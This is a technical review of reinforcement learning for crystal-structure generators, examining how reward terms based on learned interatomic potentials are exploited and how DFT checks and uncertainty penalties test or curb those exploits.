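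During training, the share of crystals on sparse hulls rose from 19% to 58%. Almost all of the increase came from single-element crystals, which have very few possible competitors. In one example, the policy arranged magnesium atoms in a face-centred cubic pattern. Real magnesium stacks the same kind of close-packed layers in a different order, and the two forms have similar energies, so the new packing counted as metastable. It also counted as unique and novel because it matched nothing in the references.

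The training produced this exploit even in a generator that had shown no tendency towards it. In the team's own evaluation, the generator trained on MP-20 went from six single-element crystals in the mSUN set per 1,000 generated to 242. A second generator, pretrained on a dataset about 20 times larger, went from none to 104 under a slightly earlier version of the reward. Larger groups made the problem worse. With that earlier reward and the same total number of crystals, groups of 16 gave 253 single-element crystals per 1,000 and groups of 32 gave 307.

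Other evaluation programs had the same gap. The team ran 20 of these packings through the published evaluation program of MatterGen, a well-known crystal generator, and 16 passed as stable, unique and novel.

The team closed the exploit by giving every single-element crystal the minimum stability score instead of withholding credit. In three runs with the earlier reward, each using a different random seed, this change left between 2 and 15 single-element crystals per 1,000.

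### The final reward

The finished reward also contains terms for novelty and variety, some of which came from Chemeleon2, the generator that Park and Walsh (2025), in *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning*, had trained with a similar method. The full formula is

$$r = -1 + c\,(r_\text{stability} + r_\text{new} + 1) + 0.4\,r_\text{diversity}.$$

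The stability term runs from −1 to 0, and a crystal gets up to 1 for being unique in its batch and absent from MP-20. The factor $c$ is 1 if a composition appears at most three times in a group and falls to 0 at six, removing all credit for stability and newness. The diversity term is higher for crystals that bring the batch's range of compositions closer to that of MP-20.

Without the diversity term, the policy used far fewer elements. When Park and Walsh removed diversity from their reward, their generator similarly produced nearly identical compositions with small changes to the cell and atomic positions, and the metrics still counted the results as unique and novel.

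The table gives the benchmark results for 2,500 crystals per run. The third column is each mSUN count minus the number of crystals on sparse hulls. A dash means the study doesn't report the number.

| Run | mSUN crystals | On well-referenced hulls | Single-element crystals in mSUN | SUN crystals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OMatG | 336 (13.4%) | 263 | 7 | 8 |
| Best 2,500 of 47,795 from original OMatG | 192 (7.7%) | 192 | 0 | 72 |
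| OMatG trained with elements frozen | 245 (9.8%) | 215 | 1 | 9 |
| OMatG, no single-element guard | 939 (37.6%) | 344 | 502 | – |
| OMatG, penalty for all sparse hulls | 841 (33.6%) | 811 | 1 | – |
| OMatG, final reward | 1,138 (45.5%) | 871 | 4 | 7 |
| OMatG, Chemeleon2's reward | 465 (18.6%) | 362 | 19 | 6 |
| Chemeleon2 as released | 915 (36.6%) | 843 | 9 | 36 |
| Chemeleon2, final reward from Prakash and colleagues | 1,093 (43.7%) | 1,070 | 0 | 52 |

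Without the single-element guard, mSUN almost tripled, from 13.4% to 37.6%, but this increase made the training look more successful than it was. Single elements made up 53.5% of the mSUN set, and the number of crystals on well-referenced hulls rose only from 263 to 344.

With the guard, the number of crystals on well-referenced hulls more than tripled, to 871. The policy still earned no credit for crystals on sparse hulls, and their share of the mSUN set was about the same after training (23.5%) as before (21.7%). Penalizing every sparse hull gave a much lower mSUN but nearly as many crystals on well-referenced hulls. Most of the guard's apparent advantage over this stricter rule therefore comes from crystals whose stability nobody can judge yet.

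### Selection and frozen elements

Two controls tested whether simpler methods could achieve the same gain. One selected the best-scoring crystals from about as many candidates as a training run evaluates, and mostly found known materials. The other trained the generator only on atomic positions and cell shapes, with the original generator still choosing the elements, and ended with a lower mSUN than the original.

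Prakash and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from learning which elements to combine. That is probably right, but the frozen-element control doesn't isolate this effect because it also left out the rewards for novelty and diversity. In addition, the relaxation used to compute its reward moved only the atoms, not the cell.

The selection control found 72 strictly stable new crystals, compared with 7 for the trained policy. The control ranked candidates by closeness to the hull and broke ties by depth below it, so it favoured crystals that count towards SUN instead of mSUN. For finding a new material predicted to be fully stable, generating many candidates and selecting the best was the more productive use of the original OMatG.

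### Exchanging rewards with Chemeleon2

The team also trained each generator with the other's reward. Chemeleon2 works on a list of numbers that a separate, fixed decoder turns into a crystal, so it doesn't choose elements directly. This decoder rarely produces single-element structures.

In Chemeleon2, the new reward raised mSUN from 36.6% to 43.7%. In OMatG, Chemeleon2's reward reached only 18.6%. Prakash and colleagues suggest it scored low because it rescales each of its terms to the same range. When they replayed the training data, only about 30% of the useful signal within groups came from energy, and the rest mostly favoured novelty and variety. Chemeleon2's reward also had no guard against single-element crystals, which made up 4.1% of the resulting mSUN set.

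The comparison depends heavily on whether crystals are relaxed before they are scored. The figures above follow each generator's own practice, with rewards computed on relaxed crystals for OMatG and unrelaxed ones for Chemeleon2. When the team added relaxation to Chemeleon2's training with the new reward, mSUN fell from 43.7% to 23.5%, well below the released model. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the study doesn't establish that the new reward is better in general.

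In the table, the generators also rank differently on well-referenced hulls. OMatG has the highest mSUN, but on those hulls Chemeleon2 with the new reward has 1,070 crystals to OMatG's 871, and far more SUN crystals. Prakash and colleagues argue that a stability claim is only as reliable as the hull it is measured against. By that standard, the indirect method of choosing elements gave the better result.

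### How independent the score is

The reward and the benchmark both use UMA and hulls built from LeMat-Bulk, and both give credit for uniqueness and novelty. Some of the increase could therefore come from training on much of what the benchmark measures.

The team measured part of this effect by removing the reward's newness term. mSUN still reached 39.3%, so about 80% of the gain didn't require direct rewards for uniqueness or novelty. The benchmark also tests novelty more strictly, using LeMat-Bulk instead of the much smaller MP-20. For stability, it adds two potentials that the reward didn't use. These could share errors with UMA, so the team also ran DFT calculations.

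### Checks with DFT

The DFT checks used PBE, with Hubbard corrections where the Materials Project applies them, and covered 90 crystals from several versions of the generator. Two calculations failed, and 67 of the other 88 crystals counted as well-referenced. For 63 of these, UMA and DFT agreed on whether the crystal was within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull, and their hull distances differed by 16 meV/atom on average.

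Only 22 of the 67 came from the final model, and the two methods agreed on 20 of them. If these 22 were a simple random sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 71% to 99%. One of the 20 agreements means little, because its error is the largest in the set. The alloy Co₁₀Ho was 101 meV/atom above the hull according to UMA, just past the limit, and 283 according to DFT, so both results exceed the limit and count as an agreement.

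The average difference was also larger for the final model (26 meV/atom) than for an earlier version without the guard (9 meV/atom). The cobalt alloy accounts for nearly a third of the final model's total difference. Across all 67 crystals, DFT hull distances averaged 10 meV/atom higher than UMA's, as one would expect if the search favoured underestimates. This bias is small compared with the 100 meV/atom limit, so errors of this kind can't explain most of the gain.

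A crystal classified as "well-referenced" may have few references on the DFT hull, because the team counted references on UMA's hull. According to the counts in the team's list, 35 of the 67 have fewer than 12 references on the DFT hull. One of them, LuPr₂Sm₅, has four, and its energy above the hull rose from 43 to 102 meV/atom when recalculated with DFT.

For the 21 crystals on sparse hulls, DFT reproduced UMA's energies about as well, with an average difference of 20 meV/atom. But the DFT hull is missing the same competing phases as the UMA hull, so this agreement can't show that those crystals are metastable. Testing that would require finding the missing phases and calculating their energies.

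### Errors in the potential or gaps in the reward

DFT could not have prevented most of these exploits. The team checked two of the oxygen–fluorine compounds, F₁₁O₃ and F₁₇O₃. Both were 73 meV/atom above the hull with UMA, and 87 and 86 meV/atom above it with DFT. Across nearly all the crystals from that run, energies from a second potential, MatterSim, differed from UMA's by a median of 15 meV/atom after a correction for constant offsets between elements. The energies were therefore roughly right, and the reward failed because the hull had so few phases.

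The DFT list also includes seven packings of single elements, and DFT put six of them within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull. These six are metastable by the benchmark's definition, but they aren't new compounds. This exploit required both a reward that ignored sparse hulls and a definition of novelty that accepts a new packing of a known element.

The lithium–oxygen crystals are the best candidates for an exploited error in the potential, but even here the cause is uncertain. The study's main text lists both the potential and the lack of competing phases as causes, while its appendix lists only the lack of phases. None of the 88 crystals with DFT results contains both lithium and oxygen, so those results can't settle which explanation is right.

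Energy errors played a small role, perhaps partly because UMA supplied both the candidate energies and the hull, so many of its errors cancelled. Betala and colleagues tested this practice on crystals with known DFT results. With a limit of 0.01 eV/atom, using UMA's own hull instead of a DFT hull raised its F1 score, which penalizes both missed stable crystals and false alarms, from 0.67 to 0.83. The penalty described earlier for crystals implausibly far below the hull also removes the incentive to exploit the largest errors.

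### Valid crystals and strict stability

Training raised mSUN, but the share of crystals that passed the benchmark's basic validity checks fell from 94.1% to 69.8%. The mSUN figures already account for this, because they count successes among all 2,500 crystals. Still, nearly a third of the final model's output is unusable, and the study doesn't explain why. The same reward in Chemeleon2 gave 98.7% valid crystals, so the reward alone can't be the cause.

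The number of strictly stable, unique and novel crystals didn't rise either, with eight before training and seven after. The reward barely favors closing the last gap to the hull, since moving from 0.05 eV/atom above it onto it adds only 0.05, while newness can add up to 1. Chemeleon2 still reached 52 such crystals with this reward, so the low number in OMatG must also depend on the generator.

### Alloys of similar metals

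The final model's output suggests another possible exploit, which none of the guards addresses. Training raised the average formation energy of its valid crystals from −0.733 to −0.055 eV/atom, so they are hardly more stable than their separate elements. Their average distance above the hull also fell, from 0.192 to 0.070 eV/atom. Both changes would occur if the policy had learned to mix metals that barely react.

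The crystals in the DFT checks fit this explanation. Of the 22 well-referenced crystals from the final model, 19 contain only metals, and six consist entirely of rare-earth metals, such as HoNdPrTb₅. Rare-earth metals are so similar that swapping one for another often changes the energy very little. Many arrangements of them will therefore lie close to the hull, and there are 2,380 ways to choose four of the 17. In practice, these metals often mix at random on the same lattice, so an ordered arrangement may not be a distinct material.

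The existing checks let such alloys through. The count of reference phases includes those made from any subset of a crystal's elements, so adding another metal can raise the count even if nobody has studied the full combination. The benchmark's validity check also automatically treats an all-metal crystal as charge-balanced.

The evidence for this exploit is limited because 22 crystals are a small sample and the team didn't select all of them at random. The exploit also can't explain the gain in Chemeleon2, where the average formation energy was −0.837 eV/atom after training with the same reward. For OMatG, recounting the 1,138 mSUN crystals with all rare-earth metals treated as one element would show how many differ only in which rare-earth metals they contain.

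## How much of the gain survives a DFT check

Prakash and colleagues recomputed 67 well-referenced crystals with DFT, which agreed with UMA on metastability for 63 of them. CliqueFlowmer, which searches for crystals that the older potential M3GNet predicts to have low formation energy, did far worse. Of the 100 crystals that M3GNet ranked most stable, DFT put only two on or below the hull. The two studies used different potentials, objectives and ways of choosing which crystals to check.

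### Searching on M3GNet's predictions

In CliqueFlowmer, one neural network encodes a crystal as a list of numbers and decodes such lists back into crystals. A smaller network predicts formation energy from the list. In *Offline Materials Optimization with CliqueFlowmer*, Kuba, Miller and colleagues (2026) trained both on the MP-20 crystals, with formation energies from M3GNet. The search starts from known crystals and adjusts their numbers for 2,000 steps to lower the predicted energy. It uses only the small network's predictions, so there are three sources of error: the small network's error relative to M3GNet, M3GNet's error relative to DFT, and DFT's own error.

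In a test on 100 crystals, searching by following the exact slope of the predicted energy raised the formation energy instead of lowering it, probably because the slope at a single point can reflect a small ripple in the fit. The team therefore switched to evolution strategies. At each step, the program tries 20 random changes and their opposites, ranks the predicted energies, and moves in the direction that ranks best. Ripples much narrower than the random changes have little effect. Because only ranks count, an absurdly low prediction has no more influence than one slightly lower than the rest. The program also uses weight decay, which pulls the numbers back towards zero, where the training crystals are concentrated, and has much the same purpose as a KL penalty.

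The team decoded 10,000 optimized crystals and used M3GNet to relax them and score their stability. A variant called CliqueFlowmer-Top kept only the 10% with the best predictions from the small network. For comparison, the team used crystals from four generators that don't optimize energy. They then took each method's 100 crystals with the lowest M3GNet energy above hull and relaxed them with DFT, using the Materials Project's settings and corrections.

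In the table, "stable" means on or below the hull, and both stability measures count only unique and novel crystals. The "short" rows come from a 1,000-step search.

| Method | Formation energy, M3GNet, all crystals (eV/atom) | Formation energy, DFT, chosen 100 (eV/atom) | Stable, M3GNet, all crystals | Stable, DFT, chosen 100 | Within 0.1 eV/atom of hull, DFT, chosen 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
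| CrystalFormer | 0.71 | −0.59 | 12.8% | 15 | 47 |
| DiffCSP | 0.59 | −0.56 | 18.6% | 2 | 27 |
| DiffCSP++ | 0.65 | −0.47 | 18.5% | 7 | 33 |
| MatterGen | 0.60 | −0.68 | 17.6% | 6 | 38 |
| CliqueFlowmer | −0.81 | −2.43 | 14.4% | 2 | 12 |
| CliqueFlowmer-Top | −0.99 | −2.87 | 13.4% | 0 | 4 |
| CliqueFlowmer, short | −0.34 | −2.15 | 8.3% | 5 | 21 |
| CliqueFlowmer-Top, short | −1.22 | −3.25 | 7.6% | 8 | 24 |

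The M3GNet and DFT formation energies can't be compared directly, because the M3GNet averages cover all the crystals and the DFT averages cover only the chosen 100. The M3GNet scale also seems to be shifted. M3GNet gives the known starting crystals an average of +0.46 eV/atom, but those crystals are within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull, so their formation energies can't be above +0.1. The difference between CliqueFlowmer and MatterGen is more informative. CliqueFlowmer's average was 1.41 eV/atom lower with M3GNet and 1.75 lower with DFT, so the gain in formation energy survived the check.

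The stability results did not survive the DFT check. M3GNet put about 1,450 of CliqueFlowmer's 10,000 crystals on or below the hull, so it must have rated all of the chosen 100 as stable. DFT put only two of the 100 on or below the hull and 12 within 0.1 eV/atom of it. More than 99% of CliqueFlowmer's crystals were unique and novel, so most of the other 88 probably failed on stability rather than uniqueness or novelty. For those that did, M3GNet's hull distance was too low by more than 0.1 eV/atom.

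The four other generators help separate the effects of selection and optimization. Choosing the crystals with the lowest M3GNet values favours underestimates from any generator, and only 2 to 15 of the crystals chosen from each of the four were stable according to DFT. But 27 to 47 were within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull, compared with 12 for CliqueFlowmer and 4 for CliqueFlowmer-Top, so optimization seems to have made the errors worse. Rewarding formation energy also contributed to the instability of many of the crystals, as it did with the fluorides in the previous section, but it doesn't explain why M3GNet rated them as stable.

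The difference between the M3GNet and DFT results was even larger in a second experiment. The search minimized a predicted band gap, with a penalty for any formation energy above −0.2 eV/atom. According to M3GNet, 99.9% of the resulting crystals were within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull, and 61.3% were stable, unique and novel. Of the 100 that M3GNet ranked most stable, DFT calculations put two new crystals within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull and none on or below it. The search had probably moved into a region where M3GNet overestimates the stability of almost every crystal.

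### Stopping the search earlier

Halving the search length made the stability results worse according to M3GNet but better according to DFT. For CliqueFlowmer-Top, the share of crystals that M3GNet predicted to be stable fell from 13.4% to 7.6%, while the number that DFT calculations placed within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull rose from 4 to 24. Anyone using M3GNet to decide when to stop would have chosen the longer search.

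The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search length, because the team also chose a new weight decay for the shorter search. For both searches, they chose the weight decay from M3GNet's results for 100 crystals. They thus used M3GNet to supply the training energies, relax the crystals, score their stability, guide the choice of settings and select crystals for DFT.

Kuba and colleagues conclude that their method is highly effective at optimizing the chosen property, but that stability rates "should be interpreted with greater caution". They attribute the fall in stability to bias from developing the method with learned models. This explanation fits the results, although the DFT check covered only the most extreme candidates. Running DFT on a random sample of the 1,450 crystals that M3GNet rated as stable would show whether the top 100 had an unusually low stability rate.

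M3GNet is also a poor guide to current potentials, which did much better in the crystal searches described earlier. It overestimates stability even without a search. *CrystalGym* (Govindarajan, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) cites two language-model generators for which 50% of the crystals were stable according to M3GNet but only 11% according to DFT.

### When one potential rewards and judges

Cao and Wang used the potential Orb both to reward their generator, CrystalFormer-RL, and to judge the main results. Reinforcement learning raised the share of crystals that were new, unique and within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull from 15.3% to 21.6%. Training the generator further on its own stable samples, without reinforcement learning, raised it to 18.3%. Both gains were smaller than the earlier one from switching to a larger training set, which had raised the share from 2.6% to 15.3%.

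Because Orb both supplied the reward and evaluated the results, the evaluation can't show whether the policy exploited Orb's errors. Orb's training data included the large database that supplied the generator's training crystals, so Orb should be fairly accurate for crystals like those the starting generator makes. It may be less reliable for the crystals that the policy learns to make.

Their DFT check came from a separate task, in which the reward was predicted band gap times predicted dielectric constant. The team generated 1,000 crystals, removed those that Orb predicted to be unstable, and recomputed the 50 with the highest predicted product. They list 26 that DFT put within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull. But 24 of these were already in the generator's dataset, which contains only crystals that earlier DFT calculations had put within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull. Those 24 were almost certain to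 pass, so 26 out of 50 is a misleading survival rate.

Only two new crystals passed, and most of the failures were probably also new, since known crystals should have passed. The survival rate for new crystals could therefore be far below half. The exact rate can't be calculated, partly because the team left out crystals containing ytterbium, for which the Materials Project had no suitable reference energies. This task didn't reward low energy, so it tested Orb as a filter rather than as the target of a search.

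The table compares these checks with the one on OMatG. The last two columns matter as much as the number of crystals, because each team drew its sample differently.

| System | Potential in the reward or search | Judge of the main results | Crystals checked with DFT | How the team chose them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueFlowmer | M3GNet | M3GNet | 100 per method | lowest M3GNet energy above hull | 12 within 0.1 eV/atom |
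| CrystalFormer-RL | Orb | Orb | 50, from the dielectric task | highest predicted product, after a filter with Orb | 26 within 0.1 eV/atom, 24 of them already known |
| OMatG, final reward | UMA | UMA, Orb and MACE | 22 on well-referenced hulls | not entirely at random | UMA and DFT agreed on 20 |

Agreement is also a different measure from survival, because it includes crystals that both methods reject.

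### Gains that relaxation would also provide

Part of an energy gain can come from better-relaxed geometry instead of better materials. Höllmer and Martiniani trained OMatG with energy rewards while holding each crystal's composition fixed, then relaxed the generated crystals with the potential MACE-MPA-0. Relaxation lowered the energies substantially but barely changed the share of crystals that matched the known structures. Reinforcement learning had also lowered the energies of the unrelaxed crystals, so Höllmer and Martiniani suggest that it builds part of the relaxation into the generator.

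Such a gain saves computing time, but it could largely disappear if every crystal were relaxed before the comparison. In Cao and Wang's experiment, relaxing the original generator's crystals gave almost half the gain that reinforcement learning did. A fair test of whether reinforcement learning found better materials would relax the crystals from both the original and the trained generator.

The choice of relaxation potential also matters. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Potentials for Crystal Structure Relaxation* (2025) relaxed crystals from a reinforcement-learning pipeline with several potentials, then used DFT to measure the drop in energy and the remaining forces. It found that a potential's accuracy on energies was a poor predictor of how well its relaxations converged. A potential can therefore do well on an energy benchmark and still stop at a structure that DFT would relax further.

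If DFT finds a force of 0.5 eV/Å on one atom, and the restoring force grows by 5 eV/Å per ångström of displacement, the atom is 0.1 Å from its DFT minimum and the crystal has 25 meV of excess energy. Several such atoms could push a good candidate over a stability limit if the DFT check doesn't relax the structure again. Relaxing it avoids this, but the crystal may turn into a known one, so its novelty needs checking again.

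### Language models trained on energies

In *Generating Stable Materials with Large Language Model Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Segal and colleagues (2025) rewarded a language model for generating low-energy crystals. They report higher predicted stability and more previously unreported structures than with the original model or supervised training.

*CrystalReasoner* gives more detailed results for a language model that receives a chemical formula and writes out a crystal. One version of the model first describes the symmetry, the surroundings of each atom and properties such as volume. The team generated 10,240 crystals with each version and judged their stability with the potential MatterSim.

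| Version | Structurally valid | On or below the hull | Average energy above hull (eV/atom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 83.8% | 3.05% | 0.497 |
| With reinforcement learning | 91.0% | 3.15% | 0.511 |
| With written descriptions | 92.0% | 3.80% | 0.484 |
| With both | 95.2% | 4.17% | 0.446 |

Without the descriptions, reinforcement learning improved validity but hardly changed stability, and the average energy rose slightly. With them, it lowered the average energy by 0.038 eV/atom. The stability reward had ten times the weight of the validity reward, so the small improvement in stability isn't simply due to a low weight.

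The team reports that DFT confirmed MatterSim's energy ordering. This supports the direction of the improvement but not necessarily its size. If MatterSim underestimated the energies of crystals from every version by the same amount, their order wouldn't change, but the share on or below the hull would be overestimated. But each request fixes the formula, so the policy can't drift towards elements whose energies MatterSim underestimates.

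### Collapse onto a few compositions

A DFT check of individual crystals won't show that a generator keeps proposing the same few materials. Prakash and colleagues describe this kind of collapse as the known failure of reinforcement learning for crystals.

MatInvent, which Chen, Guo and colleagues introduced in 2025, counters this by lowering the reward when a composition appears repeatedly. OMatG's penalty for repeated compositions comes from this rule. Teams have also added diversity rewards, like Chemeleon2's, and changed how they reward uniqueness. Some multiply the objectives together, so a high score on one can't offset a very low score on another.

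Penalizing repetition also gives some protection against false minima. If an error affects only one composition, the policy can't fill its output with that composition without losing reward. But the penalty does little when the error affects a whole family of compositions, because the policy can spread its output over many members of the family and still produce mostly false discoveries.

### DFT inside the training loop

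Govindarajan and colleagues compute the reward with DFT instead of a learned potential. In CrystalGym, the policy receives the unit cell and atomic positions of a known cubic crystal with the elements removed. It fills the 4 to 8 positions one at a time, choosing from 18 or 30 elements. A DFT program then evaluates the finished crystal, and the reward depends on how close its density, band gap or bulk modulus (resistance to compression) is to a target. None of these rewards is an energy, but the experiments show what training on DFT involves.

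A density or band gap calculation took about 20 seconds, and a bulk modulus calculation took about 130 seconds because it needs energies at several volumes. At 20 seconds each, evaluating the 48,000 crystals in one of OMatG's training runs one after another would take 11 days. If each crystal also needed 100 relaxation steps of 20 seconds each, it would take three years. The actual run, which used UMA, took about eight hours. Running the calculations in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. CrystalGym skips relaxation because it requires so much computation.

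Of the four standard learning algorithms tested, DQN and Rainbow, which learn to estimate the value of each choice, usually improved steadily when training on a single crystal structure. PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, often settled quickly on a good density or bulk modulus but failed on band gaps. The fourth, SAC, didn't learn any of the tasks. In the hardest setting, the algorithms trained on five structures with unusual target values and then had to fill two new ones. All except SAC could reach the target density, but none did well on band gap or bulk modulus.

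Govindarajan and colleagues call DFT rewards noisy, but much of the difficulty comes from failed calculations, not random variation. More than 20% of the band gap calculations failed, each earning a reward of −1. A successful calculation earned

$$r = e^{-(g-g_\text{target})^2},$$

where $g$ is the computed band gap in eV. With a target of 1.12 eV, a crystal with no band gap still earns 0.29. Switching from a failed calculation to an ordinary metal therefore gains 1.29, while going from there to a perfect answer gains only another 0.71. PPO learned to avoid failures and then stayed at a band gap of zero.

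The team trained a larger model, a language model with eight billion parameters, on density. It learned to fill a single structure, but after 10,000 attempts it had made no progress on filling five, which DQN and Rainbow had learned to do.

Making DFT fast enough for training can also introduce new errors. CrystalGym treats every crystal as nonmagnetic, even though its larger set of elements includes iron, cobalt and nickel. For a given functional and structure, ruling out magnetism can only raise the computed energy or leave it unchanged, so this error alone wouldn't make a candidate look too stable in an energy reward. But if the same settings were used to compute the reference energy of metallic iron, that energy would be roughly 0.5 eV/atom too high, and iron compounds would look too stable. Skipping relaxation is another compromise, because the fixed cell may not suit the new elements.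 Many of the generated crystals had positive formation energies.

### The functional's error remains

With careful settings, a DFT reward removes the error that came from the potential, even for structures unlike anything in a potential's training data. The functional's error remains, and the policy now optimizes directly against it. Common functionals underestimate band gaps, for example, so if the target is 2 eV, a crystal that earns the maximum reward will usually have a larger gap in reality.

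Similarly, a policy trained on PBE energies would receive full reward for the loosely packed sodium cyanamide and the misplaced protons described earlier.

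## Uncertainty estimates as a brake on the optimizer

DFT is too slow to score every candidate in most training runs, and many candidates don't need it because the learned potential is already accurate for them. If each predicted energy came with an error estimate, a designer could keep the fast reward and lower it wherever that estimate was large. Several methods produce such an estimate, called the uncertainty and written $u$ here. These methods find many ordinary errors, but they can fail badly on the kinds of structures that an optimizer picks.

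### How a potential can estimate its own error

The most common method is a committee. Someone trains $N$ potentials that differ in their random starting values or in the part of the data they see, and takes the standard deviation of their energies:

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(E_i-\bar{E}\right)^2}.$$

If four members predict that a crystal lies at −0.24, −0.15, −0.05 and +0.04 eV/atom relative to the hull, the average is −0.10 and $u$ is 0.12. Each member needs a hull computed with its own energies, as a single potential does. A committee of $N$ independent potentials needs $N$ times the computation, which is a serious obstacle for universal potentials.

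Beck, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models*, reduce the computation a committee needs by duplicating only the last part of the network. All the members share the layers that describe each atom's surroundings, and each member has its own small output head that turns that description into an energy. The spread in energy then takes almost no extra computation, but the spread in forces takes more because the program has to work backwards through the network once per head. The team also added heads to an existing universal potential, MACE-MP-0, without changing the rest of it.

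Bayesian neural networks replace each fixed parameter with a probability distribution. To make a prediction, the program draws many sets of parameters and measures how much the resulting energies vary. This requires training only one network but evaluating it many times.

A Gaussian process predicts a structure's energy from its similarity to structures with known energies, and gives a variance as well:

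$$u(x)^2 = c(x,x) - \mathbf{c}^{T}\left(C+\sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}\mathbf{c}.$$

Here $c$ is the similarity function, $\mathbf{c}$ lists the similarities between the new structure $x$ and the training structures, $C$ holds the similarities among the training structures, and $\sigma_n$ is the assumed noise. With one training structure, no noise and similarities scaled from 0 to 1, the uncertainty becomes $u=\sqrt{1-s^2}$, where $s$ is the similarity, which gives 0.14 at a similarity of 0.99 and 0.44 at 0.9. The formula contains no energies, so the variance depends on where the training data lie and on the chosen similarity function, not on whether nearby predictions have been right. The computing time of the standard calculation grows with the cube of the number of training structures, so it suits a search on one compound better than a universal potential.

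Other methods directly measure how far a new structure is from the training data, usually by comparing a network's internal descriptions of atoms. This needs only one potential, plus a stored set of descriptions to search through. But expressing the uncertainty in units of energy requires fitting a rule to convert the distance.

The last option is to train a separate model to predict errors. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Mehdi, Cho and Isayev, 2026) describes one called PROBE. It uses a trained potential's internal representations to estimate the probability that the energy error is below a set limit. PROBE adds less than 1% to the computing time, but training it requires reference energies for many structures.

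### Subtracting the uncertainty

A cautious reward treats each structure as less stable than the potential predicts:

$$r = -(E + k\,u),$$

where $k$ sets the degree of caution. The table applies this to three invented crystals, including the one from the committee example. Energies are distances above the hull in eV/atom.

| Crystal | True energy | Predicted energy | $u$ | Reward, $k=0$ | Reward, $k=2$ |
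|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| False minimum | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.12 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Good but unusual | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.21 |

The false minimum ranks first at $k=0$ and below the ordinary crystal at any $k$ above 1.5. The uncertainty estimate doesn't have to be accurate to change this ranking. Even $E+2u$ puts the false minimum only 0.14 eV/atom above the hull, less than half its true distance. But the best of the three crystals drops from second place to last, because its predicted energy is also uncertain.

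A policy can also keep generating the false minimum after it ranks below the ordinary crystal. Under the optimal policy described earlier, with $\tau=0.1$ eV/atom, the reward multiplies the false minimum's probability relative to the ordinary crystal's by 4.5 at $k=0$ and by 0.61 at $k=2$. With the true energies, the factor would be 0.09, so the policy at $k=2$ still generates the false minimum nearly seven times too often relative to the ordinary crystal.

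The penalty affects training only through differences in $u$ between candidates, because equal uncertainties would lower every reward by the same amount. Multiplying every $u$ by the same factor has the same effect as changing $k$. A useful estimate therefore has to be larger for structures with larger errors, not just right on average.

A penalty proportional to $u$ can also be too weak for extreme errors. One potential underestimated the energy of a silver perchlorate structure by about 10 eV/atom, and at $k=2$ such a structure would score higher than the ordinary crystal unless $u$ exceeded 5 eV/atom. Capping the energy reward at zero, its value on the hull, before subtracting $ku$ solves this, because any uncertainty then makes the structure's total reward negative. Capping after the subtraction doesn't help, because a large enough error in the energy would still earn the full reward.

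### Hard thresholds and abstaining

A hard threshold gives the minimum reward to every structure whose uncertainty $u$ exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.05 eV/atom, the false minimum and the unusual crystal would both get the minimum reward, however low their predicted energies. This keeps extreme errors from being rewarded, as long as $u$ exceeds the limit for them. But a structure at 0.049 eV/atom keeps its full reward, so the threshold doesn't favor a structure at 0.01 over it. The unusual crystal also gets the same reward as a failed calculation, whereas under the proportional penalty it could still score highest if its energy were low enough.

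Abstaining means giving an uncertain structure no score. This is sensible in a one-off screen, where a chemist can set the structure aside or compute it with DFT, but it works less well in training. If the three crystals formed a group, only the ordinary one would have a score, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. There would also be nothing to push the policy away from uncertain structures, which is how OMatG drifted towards crystals on sparse hulls in the run described earlier.

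*Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) tests a milder form of abstaining. One of its strategies leaves the reward unchanged but gives uncertain molecules less influence on each update. The paper describes this as more stable than altering the reward, because the score keeps its meaning. However, the strategy still reinforces uncertain molecules with high scores, only more slowly. The study used predictors of molecular properties, so its results may not carry over to energies.

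### Why structure searches use the opposite sign

Some searches for low-energy structures *subtract* the uncertainty from the energy, which makes uncertain structures more attractive. In Bisbo and Hammer (2019), in *Efficient global structure optimization with a machine learned surrogate model*, the method is called GOFEE. It starts with a few DFT energies and fits a Gaussian process to them. In each round it creates many new candidates, relaxes them using the fitted model, and selects the one with the lowest value of

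$$E - k\,u.$$

It then runs DFT on that structure and on a copy moved slightly in the direction of the forces, and refits the model to all the results.

Rewarding uncertainty makes sense while the model is still learning. A search guided by predicted energy alone collects data only where the model predicts low energies. If the model predicts too high an energy for a real minimum, the search may never go there and correct the mistake. A bonus for uncertainty directs some of the DFT calculations to unexplored structures. On a tin oxide surface, GOFEE needed about a hundredth as many DFT calculations as an evolutionary algorithm.

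In *Global optimization of atomistic structure enhanced by machine learning*, Bisbo and Hammer (2020) measured how $k$ affects searches on a titanium dioxide surface with 27 movable atoms. They ran 75 searches for each value, using a semi-empirical method instead of DFT to save time. With $k=1$, about 30% of searches found the best structure within 200 reference calculations, but only about 70% had after 800. With $k$ between 4 and 8, 90% succeeded within 800. They chose $k=2$ as a compromise. On a larger version of the problem, using the bonus only to select structures and not to relax them worked significantly worse, probably because it produced less varied training data.

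When Bisbo and Hammer used a single length scale for similarity, the fitted scale tended to be much longer than the distance between neighbouring minima, so the uncertainty estimates were too small and searches got stuck more often. Adding a shorter length scale with only 1% of the weight largely fixed this.

The same rule is still in use with newer potentials. *Active Δ-learning with universal potentials for global structure optimization* (2025) also sets $k$ to 2 and sends the lowest-scoring structure to DFT.

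This sign would be dangerous in a reward that is never checked against DFT. With $r=-(E-2u)$, the false minimum in the table gets a reward of +0.34, the unusual crystal +0.19 and the ordinary crystal −0.01. GOFEE would compute the false minimum's energy next, get 0.30 eV/atom, and refit the model, which removes both the error and the bonus. A policy trained without DFT would receive the bonus every time it produced the structure. At $\tau=0.1$, the reward would multiply the ratio of the false minimum's probability to the ordinary crystal's by 33, compared with 4.5 for a reward that ignored uncertainty.

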